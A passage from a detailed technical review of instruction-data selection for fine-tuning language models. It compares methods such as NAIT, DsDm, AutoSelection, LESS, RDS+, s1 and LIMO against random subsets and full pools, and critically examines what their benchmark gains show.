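| LESS | 54.7 | 65.1 | 30.6 | 33.5 |
| NAS | 55.7 | 67.2 | 32.4 | 34.7 |

NAS had the best average among the selection methods in all four settings, by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Tuning may have given it an advantage, because Ma and colleagues chose the layer it uses by comparing models trained on selections from seven layers.

NAIT reduces the target to one direction per layer. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, describe these steps:

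1. Run examples of the target task through the model. In each layer, subtract the activations at the first token from those at the last.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the direction $v_l$ along which these differences vary most in layer $l$. Reverse the direction if it points away from the average difference.
3. Score each candidate by $\sum_l A_l \cdot v_l$, where $A_l$ is its activation vector in layer $l$, and keep the highest scores.

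The second step may miss what the target examples have in common. Suppose three arithmetic problems give the differences (5, 1), (5, 3) and (5, 5). All three raise the first neuron by 5, but the direction of greatest variation is (0, 1), which gives that neuron zero weight. The method also does not compare the target task with other tasks, so the direction could reflect something that varies in any set of texts, such as length.

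The selections are consistent with this concern. Chen and colleagues selected 10% of Alpaca-GPT4 for each of five targets, and report that 58.87% of the selected data overlapped across targets. They interpret the overlap as a core of examples useful for every task. One example selected for the passage-reading benchmark TyDiQA was a request for two Thai recipes. Length can't explain all of NAIT's results, though. Llama 2 7B averaged 32.9 on five benchmarks when fine-tuned on the longest examples, 34.0 on randomly selected examples, and 35.2 on examples NAIT selected with all five targets combined.

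NAIT also beat random selection with Qwen 2.5 7B, by 75.2 to 73.4, with most of the gain coming from TyDiQA. In a target-by-target comparison with Llama 2 7B, it beat LESS on TyDiQA (47.8 to 45.2) and BBH (40.5 to 39.7), but not on MMLU (47.8 to 48.1). However, NAIT could use thousands of target examples, including 49,400 for TyDiQA, while LESS used the small query sets from its original experiments. Still, NAIT often beat random selection with as few as 16 target examples.

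Scoring 52,000 examples with this method took 1.3 hours on one graphics processor and cost an estimated $1.52, compared with 9.9 hours and $11.33 for LESS.

Neither NAS nor NAIT controls for answer format. Ma and colleagues count a matching format as a merit, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the selections partly on whether their format suited the target. NAS received the highest ratings, but those ratings are doubtful. For what the paper describes as the same TyDiQA example, GPT-4o-mini described the task as answering a question about a passage when it rated two of the methods, but as translating from Gujarati when it rated NAS.

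Chen and colleagues note that NAIT, LESS and embeddings all picked multiple-choice questions when the target was MMLU. Changing the answer format also changes the tokens that produce the activations, so activation scores could have the same weakness that Kim and colleagues found in gradients. Their 35 datasets vary task and format separately, so they would be a good test of this. Until someone runs that test, the chosen layer and features remain a proxy for the skill.

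### Learning from many training runs

Another approach is to observe what training data does. A datamodel predicts a model's loss on a target from the list of examples in its training set. In the simplest version, each example $z$ has a fixed weight $w_z$, and the predicted loss is the sum of the weights:

$$\hat{L}(\mathcal{S}) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{S}} w_z$$

We estimate the weights by training models on random subsets and fitting the weights to the models' losses. Suppose the pool has four examples, and models trained on the pairs AB, AC, BC and CD have losses of 1.3, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1. The weights that fit are 0.8 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.7 for C and 0.4 for D. The best pair should be B and D, with a predicted loss of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, although we never trained a model on that pair.

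This procedure makes no assumption about what useful data looks like, but earlier work needed at least thousands of trained models. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DSDM*, used a cheaper estimate to select pretraining data. They trained four small models with 125 million parameters, then approximated the effect of each example from its gradient. In its basic form, the estimated benefit of training example $z$ for query $q$ is

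$$g_q^{\top}\,(G^{\top}G)^{-1}\,g_z\,(1 - p_z)$$

Here $g_q$ and $g_z$ are gradients of the model's output, $G$ contains the gradients of all the training examples, and $p_z$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer for $z$. The middle term reduces the influence of gradient directions that many examples share, and the last term reduces the influence of examples the model has already learned. DsDm is therefore closer to LESS than to a direct measurement.

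DsDm worked well in pretraining. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on its selection from a web collection averaged 38.3% on 15 benchmarks, compared with 36.3% for random data. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on random data with twice the compute also averaged 38.3%. DSIR, which matches word statistics, did no better than random selection overall.

The useful text often didn't look like the target. For SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia passages, DSIR selected encyclopedic prose, while DsDm's selections included a dictionary entry and a sofa advert that posed a question. Some of DsDm's selections for other targets looked like nonsense. This suggests that a person or language model judging relevance by reading might reject helpful data, at least in pretraining.

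Engstrom and colleagues say the method takes relatively little computation, but that depends on the size of the final model. Training the four small models took about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Computing their gradients for 217 million passages would take another $6.7 \times 10^{20}$, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model took only $2.0 \times 10^{20}$. Selection would save more computation than it uses if the final model were much larger, or if a developer reused the gradients for many targets.

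The method still uses small models as proxies for the large one and measures the capability indirectly, through loss on sample questions. Like LESS scores, the weights do not account for interactions between examples.

### Training and testing every candidate recipe

When the pool is small, a developer can run complete fine-tuning trials. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches over recipes, which are ordered sequences of selection steps. One recipe filters by the variety of word sequences and then by activation similarity, removes near-duplicates, and finally draws a random sample.

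The AutoSelection method first tries three recipes that keep a small, medium or large share of the pool. It then proposes five variations on the best one, with help from a language model that summarises the results so far. A statistical model predicts their scores, and a ranking step picks one variation for a full trial. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the subset that variation selects and test it on GPQA (difficult science questions), GSM8K, BBH and MMLU. After four trials without improvement, the search moves to a different starting recipe. It ends after 15 trials.

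The pool had 90,000 examples. The scores below are averages over the four benchmarks. MONA is an activation-based method from the NAS researchers, and it can also be used as a step in the recipes.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 17.9 | 38.8 | 45.4 |
| Random subset | 18.8 | 39.4 | 45.0 |
| MONA alone | 18.2 | 39.1 | 46.2 |
| Random recipe search | 17.7 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
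| AutoSelection | 19.7 | 42.2 | 49.1 |

AutoSelection had the best average with every model, while activation matching alone beat a random subset only with the largest model. The order of steps in the recipe above also seemed to matter, as swapping the first two lowered the average from 41.6 to 40.7 over three random seeds.

The only remaining proxy is the set of benchmarks used in the trials. The search picks the best of 15 scores on the same four benchmarks used to report the results, so some of its lead is probably luck. Over three seeds, the recipe averages 41.6, which is lower than the 42.2 in the table but still above the best single-step method's 40.5.

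With the Llama model, the whole gain over a random subset came from GPQA, where the score rose from 19.4 to 26.8. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25. The selected data may have taught the model to give a readable answer, with little effect on its knowledge of science. The gains with the 3B model are more convincing, since they include eight points on GSM8K and five on BBH.

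Two graph-reasoning benchmarks are a fairer test because the search did not use them. On these, AutoSelection beat the random subset by 1.7, 2.8 and 4.5 points with the three models. However, the full pool did better than AutoSelection with Llama, and random recipe search did equally well with the 3B model.

Each search requires 15 fine-tuning runs and 15 evaluations, in addition to the scores that the recipes use. Searching with a small model can reduce the compute required. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on subsets found with the 1.5B model, the subsets' rankings on the two models had a correlation of 0.82. This would be enough to rule out poor subsets but not to identify the best one reliably.

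TMAP, the method in *Learning Multi-Indicator Weights for Data Selection* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), does not use trial training. It combines existing scores, such as IFD, length and quality ratings, and searches for the best weight for each. To test a set of weights, it puts the examples those weights select into the model's prompt as demonstrations, three at a time, and measures the model's accuracy on a small set of questions. It repeats this about 200 times.

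When fine-tuned on the 30% of GSM8K's training set that TMAP selected, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 79.0 and Llama 3 8B scored 66.0, compared with 75.3 and 61.5 for random selection. Without fine-tuning, the models scored 79.1 and 72.1, so TMAP mainly reduced the loss from fine-tuning. Its trials are also still a proxy for an example's value in training, because a demonstration can help by showing the model how to lay out an answer, even if training on it would teach no arithmetic.

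## How much data can a small selected subset replace?

When researchers report that a small subset can replace a large pool, they may mean that it trains a model to the same score as the full pool, that it beats a random subset of the same size, or that it teaches everything the full pool does. Any of these can be true without the others. In a repetitive pool, even a random 5% might match the full pool, so a selected 5% that does the same doesn't show that the selection method helped. A selected subset can also beat a random one and still fall well short of the full pool. A subset chosen for arithmetic could match the full pool on arithmetic tests while leaving out all of the pool's code.

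### LESS with 5% of the pool

Xia and colleagues compared LESS's 5% subsets with random 5% subsets and with the full pool of 270,000 pairs. To measure how far selection makes up for the missing data, we can calculate how much of the gap between the random subset and the full pool it closes:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{selected} - \text{random}}{\text{full pool} - \text{random}}$$

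For Llama 2 7B on MMLU, this is (50.2 − 46.5)/(51.6 − 46.5) = 3.7/5.1, or 73%.

| Model and benchmark | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Full pool | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B, BBH | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 | 60% |
| Llama 2 7B, TyDiQA | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 | Over 100% |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 | 55% |
| Llama 2 13B, BBH | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 95% |
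| Llama 2 13B, TyDiQA | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 | Over 100% |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 | Over 100% |
| Mistral 7B, BBH | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 | No gap to close |
| Mistral 7B, TyDiQA | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 | Over 100% |

LESS beat the full pool in five of the nine comparisons. It beat random selection in all nine, by an average of 2.5 points. But the random subsets trailed the full pool by only 1.8 points on average, and with Mistral 7B on BBH, the random subset beat it by 1.5 points. Much of the saving in data therefore comes from redundancy in the pool, since a model can do without most of it with little loss on these benchmarks.

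The share of the gap that a subset closes is unreliable when the gap is small. For Llama 2 13B on MMLU, the gap is 1.1 points, and the LESS score has a standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs. A LESS score one standard deviation higher would raise the share from 55% to 118%.

LESS chose a different 5% of the pool for each benchmark, so these results don't show that a single 5% subset can replace the whole pool. A developer who wanted one model for all three benchmarks would have to combine the subsets, which could take up to 15% of the pool. When Dai and colleagues used LESS to select for seven benchmarks at once, it did about as well as random selection. Xia and colleagues say that the discarded 95% may contain useful data, and they leave finding the best cut-off to later work.

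### RDS+ with 6% of a larger pool

Ivison and colleagues tested whether a single subset could replace a pool of 5.8 million pairs for seven benchmarks. A model trained on 326,000 examples selected by RDS+, about 6% of the pool, averaged 50.8, compared with 50.9 for a model trained on the full pool. A balanced random subset of the same size averaged only 47.5, so the selection method mattered here. Models trained on RDS+ selections of more than a million examples outperformed the full-pool model.

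Selection reduced compute less than it reduced the amount of training data. Scoring the pool, selecting 326,000 examples and training on them took about 39% as much compute as training on everything.

The matching average also hid some losses. On MMLU, the RDS+ subset scored 50.2, while a uniform random subset of the same size scored 52.2. On AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended chat, the RDS+ subset scored 45.6. When RDS+ used the Arena Hard prompts as queries, it chose a different 326,000 examples from the same pool, and the AlpacaEval score rose to 59.4. The original subset had evidently left out many examples that help with chat. But the Arena Hard selection scored almost eight points lower than the original subset on SQuAD and over four points lower on TyDiQA.

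### A thousand examples for a chat assistant

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known result with a small dataset, from fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. On 300 prompts, people tended to prefer the resulting model's answers to those from the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and they rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

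LIMA's examples are mostly human-written and weren't selected from Alpaca's data. The comparison shows that training on 1,000 careful answers can work better than training on 52,000 ordinary ones, but not that a selection method could find 1,000 equally good examples in an existing pool.

A second experiment tested quantity more directly by training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on increasingly large sets of well-rated answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. ChatGPT graded the trained models' helpfulness from 1 to 6, and the grades stopped rising even though the largest set was 16 times the size of the smallest. When the number of examples was held at 2,000, filtering the answers for quality raised the grade by half a point. But a general helpfulness grade might not reflect an improvement in a particular skill.

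The 1,000 examples also left gaps. They included no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 such conversations to the training data, it failed on one of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The training data included only 13 unsafe requests, and the model responded unsafely to six of 30 sensitive prompts.

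Chen and colleagues selected the AlpaGasus subset, about 9,000 pairs, from the Alpaca dataset. A model fine-tuned on the subset beat one fine-tuned on all of Alpaca when GPT-4 was the judge, but not on MMLU. In Diddee and Ippolito's tests, the selection method didn't consistently beat random selection.

### A thousand examples for reasoning

Two teams made similar claims about competition mathematics. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could answer. From the rest, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favouring those with long reasoning, until they had 1,000 examples. These include 384 from sources they considered good enough to need no further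 filtering.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set, on other sets of 1,000 and on the whole pool:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 selected (s1) | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions. Training on the selected set closed 80% of the gap between random selection and the full pool on AIME and 92% on GPQA, and it slightly outperformed the full pool on MATH500. It took 7 GPU hours instead of 394, although the researchers first had to generate reasoning for the whole pool.

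These figures are uncertain because the tests are small. On AIME, the selected set beat the random one by four problems, and the full pool beat the selected set by one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the full pool and the selected set runs from −13.3 to +20 points, so the selected set may be as good as the full pool, but the full pool could be much better. The choice of examples made less difference on MATH500. The model scored 84.0 before fine-tuning, so training on 1,000 random examples produced nearly three quarters of the gain from the selected 1,000.

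Much larger datasets from other groups gave better results. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6 on AIME. The best score for s1 was 56.7, reached when the researchers forced it to keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match DeepSeek's result. The source of the reasoning matters too, because a third model, trained on only 17,000 examples with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.3.

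Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used even fewer examples. They started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817 that even strong reasoning models often failed to solve. They also looked for solutions that were well organised, explained the difficult steps and included checks of the work. After training on these examples, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 57.1 on AIME 2024. Its average over ten benchmarks was 72.8, compared with 58.3 after training on 114,000 examples from the OpenThoughts project and 49.9 before fine-tuning.

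The datasets in this comparison differ in both their problems and their solutions. The team didn't train a model on LIMO's own starting pool or on a random 817 problems from it, so we can't tell how much the selection contributed. Another of their experiments suggests that hard problems account for a good deal of the result. The same model scored 51.5 on AIME 2024 after training on 500 past AIME problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, 16 points higher than after training on easier problems.

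The skill-tree method from the previous section also chose 1,000 reasoning examples. Its pool held 100,000, but selection alone raised the score by at most half a point compared with choosing 1,000 at random.

### Reasoning with a million examples

In *OpenThoughts*, by contrast, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found that scores rose strongly as they increased the dataset from 316 to 31,600 examples. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build reasoning datasets, mostly by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples. They then expanded the best recipe to 1.2 million examples to train OpenThinker3-7B.

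| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

These models differ in more than dataset size. From the third to the fourth, the dataset grew by about a fifth and the AIME 2025 score rose by nearly 15 points, but the recipe also changed, with different questions and a different model writing the solutions. The experiments with up to 31,600 examples are better evidence for the effect of size because they kept the recipe fixed.

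With the number of examples fixed, the best filters for difficulty or response length still raised scores by 4 points in mathematics and 6 in coding over random filtering. Selection can also produce a large dataset. OpenThoughts filtered millions of questions and still trained on over a million examples.

Guha and colleagues also found that their final dataset gave better results than LIMO and an updated version of s1 across a range of sizes. This doesn't directly contradict the finding that LIMO outperformed OpenThoughts, since Ye and colleagues used an earlier version of OpenThoughts and a model more than four times as large.

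In *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 selected examples came within 0.6% of one trained on a full medical reasoning dataset, M23K. Another model, trained on 5,000 selected mathematics examples, matched OpenThinker-7B, whose training data included 89,000 mathematics examples. But OpenThinker-7B is an early model, and the later OpenThinker3-7B scored more than twice as high on both AIME tests. Matching the older model doesn't show that 5,000 examples could replace the 1.2 million used to train OpenThinker3-7B.

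*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports AIME 2024 scores for DeepSeek's R1-Distill-7B, a model that could already reason at length. After training on 200, 500, 800, 1,000 and 2,000 examples, it scored 50.0, 50.0, 46.7, 52.5 and 51.6, respectively. Ten times as much data made almost no difference to accuracy.

### Why a small subset can be enough

One explanation is that fine-tuning draws out abilities the model acquired in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues call this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis in LIMA. Muennighoff and colleagues extend the idea to reasoning, an ability they think the model already has and fine-tuning only needs to activate. Ye and colleagues agree but add that the model needs examples that show it how to use its knowledge, and room to reason at length.

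The s1 results fit this view. A language model graded only 53.6% of the selected solutions as correct, yet training on them greatly improved the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Wrong solutions can still show how to break a problem down, check a step and try another approach, but they are less likely to teach new mathematical knowledge.

Another explanation is that pools are redundant. Suppose a pool of 100,000 examples contains 1,000 distinct lessons, each repeated 100 times. A perfect selection could cover all of them with 1,000 examples. By the earlier formula for random sampling, 1,000 random examples would cover about 63% of the lessons, and 5,000 would cover about 99%. Redundancy alone would therefore give selection a large advantage with small budgets and almost none with larger ones. Real pools have some common lessons and some very rare ones, so the advantage could persist at larger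 budgets for rare skills.

Experiments show directly that much of a training set can be redundant. In the coverage experiments by Pandia and colleagues, accuracy usually stopped rising at or before half the data, even with random selection. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 solutions to mathematics problems. Training on all of them gave an average benchmark score of 41.9, and training on a random half gave 41.6. Their pipeline collects many answers to each question, so the other half may have added few new problems.

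A third possibility is that some data in the full pool makes the model worse. Xia and colleagues suggest this to explain why LESS often beat the full pool, particularly with the stronger base models. It would also explain why RDS+ selections of over a million examples beat all 5.8 million. Redundancy alone can explain why a subset matches the full pool, but not why it does better.

However, harmful examples can't easily explain why a random 5% beat the full pool with Mistral 7B on BBH, because a random subset contains about the same proportion of them as the pool. The amount of training may matter more, since each additional update can move a strong model further from what it already does well. In that case, a developer might get the same benefit by training on the full pool for fewer steps. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could compare a model trained on the selected subset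 with one trained on a random subset and one trained on the full pool for the same number of steps.

Wrong answers also seem to do less harm than expected. When Guha and colleagues used a GPT model to filter out incorrect mathematics solutions, the average score was 40.0, compared with 41.6 for a random selection of the same size. One possible reason is that harder problems have more wrong solutions, so the filter removed hard problems that were useful for training.

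### Skills the base model lacks

These explanations have different implications for a skill the base model lacks. If small datasets only draw out existing abilities, 1,000 carefully chosen examples won't be enough, and the model will need many more examples or further pretraining. If the pool is redundant, a small subset should teach the skill as well as the full pool does, as long as it covers everything distinct that the pool teaches. If the pool contains harmful data, removing it should help the model learn from the good examples, but the subset may still need to be large enough to include most of them.

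Ye and colleagues also trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0 on AIME 2024 and 60.4 on MATH500, compared with 57.1 and 94.8 for the newer Qwen2.5 model. The two models have the same number of parameters, but Qwen2.5's pretraining included better data for mathematics and code. This fits the view that the examples work by drawing out what a model learned in pretraining. However, the older model might have learned more from fine-tuning on a much larger dataset, which the researchers didn't test.

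The results from OpenThoughts suggest that a larger dataset can make up for some of what a model lacks. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept improving with more examples, whereas s1 and LIMO started from a 32-billion-parameter model that was probably better at mathematics. In *Hint Tuning*, the model had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek's large dataset, and further examples hardly changed its accuracy. These studies suggest that the number of examples needed depends on how much of the skill the model already has, but this conclusion is tentative because they used different models, problems and solutions.

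A developer could check for an existing ability by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. Muennighoff and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct up to 64 attempts and took its most common answer, but it still scored lower than s1. This doesn't rule out an existing ability, because an answer that the model reaches in only five of 64 attempts would usually not be its most common one. Counting the problems the model solves at least once would be more informative, although lucky guesses would inflate the count on multiple-choice tests.

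### Effects on later training

Even if training on a subset works as well as training on the full pool, it might make it harder for the model to learn something else later. Developers often fine-tune in stages, for example on general instructions, then mathematics, then code. *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Zeng and Yang, 2026) examines whether the best subset for one stage makes the next stage harder.

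They give a simple argument for why this could happen. As in the derivation of LESS, a small training step lowers the loss on another task if the training gradient and that task's gradient have a positive inner product, and raises it if the inner product is negative. Suppose the gradient for the current task is (1, 0) and the gradient for the next task is (0, 1). Two subsets have average gradients of (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). Training on either subset lowers the current task's loss equally, but the first lowers the next task's loss and the second raises it. A selection method based only on the current task has no basis for choosing between them.

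Yang and colleagues expect a selected subset to be less likely to help with an unknown future task when its gradients all point in similar directions. The argument shows that this can happen, but not that it usually does. A narrow subset could help if the next task needs changes in that same direction.

The comparison of selection methods covered five stages: general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety. Each method selected 25% of the data at each stage. In the table, next-stage learning measures how well the model does early in the following stage, and forgetting is the average drop from its best earlier scores.

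| Selection method | Current score | Next-stage learning | Forgetting | Weakest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 | 49.8 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 | 43.2 |
| Gradient-based | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 | 41.7 |
| Highest quality rating | 61.1 | 0.57 | 7.5 | 44.9 |
| Diversity | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 50.6 |
| LHAS | 61.4 | 0.67 | 3.9 | 53.1 |

Gradient-based selection had the highest score on the current stage but did worst on all three other measures. Random selection had the lowest current-stage score, yet its models learned the next stage faster and forgot about half as much. LHAS, the paper's own method, gives extra weight to examples that cover neglected skills or resemble a small sample of possible future tasks, and penalises selecting similar examples repeatedly. It scored one point lower than gradient-based selection on the current stage and did best on the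 other measures. The sample of future tasks gives it information that the other methods don't have.

The effect was strongest when consecutive stages had little in common, such as mathematics followed by code or safety. When the stages shared many skills, selecting by loss or gradient could help with the next stage. A developer who plans no further training, or knows that the next task will be similar, has less reason to accept a lower score now.

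These figures warrant more caution than most. The paper doesn't name the 8-billion-parameter model it used, lists alternative datasets for some stages without specifying which it chose, and describes its results as reflecting "LoRA-style adaptation dynamics". It is therefore unclear to what extent the figures come from actual fine-tuning runs. They also may not apply to LESS, because the gradient-based method favours examples with large gradients, while LESS ignores gradient size and selects examples that match a target.

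Another paper, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, offers this concern some support. In its comparison, the data that gave lower scores after fine-tuning gave higher scores after reinforcement learning. But Yang and colleagues don't include a model trained on the full pool at every stage, so we can't tell whether a developer who expects to train the model again should choose a broader subset or keep all the data.
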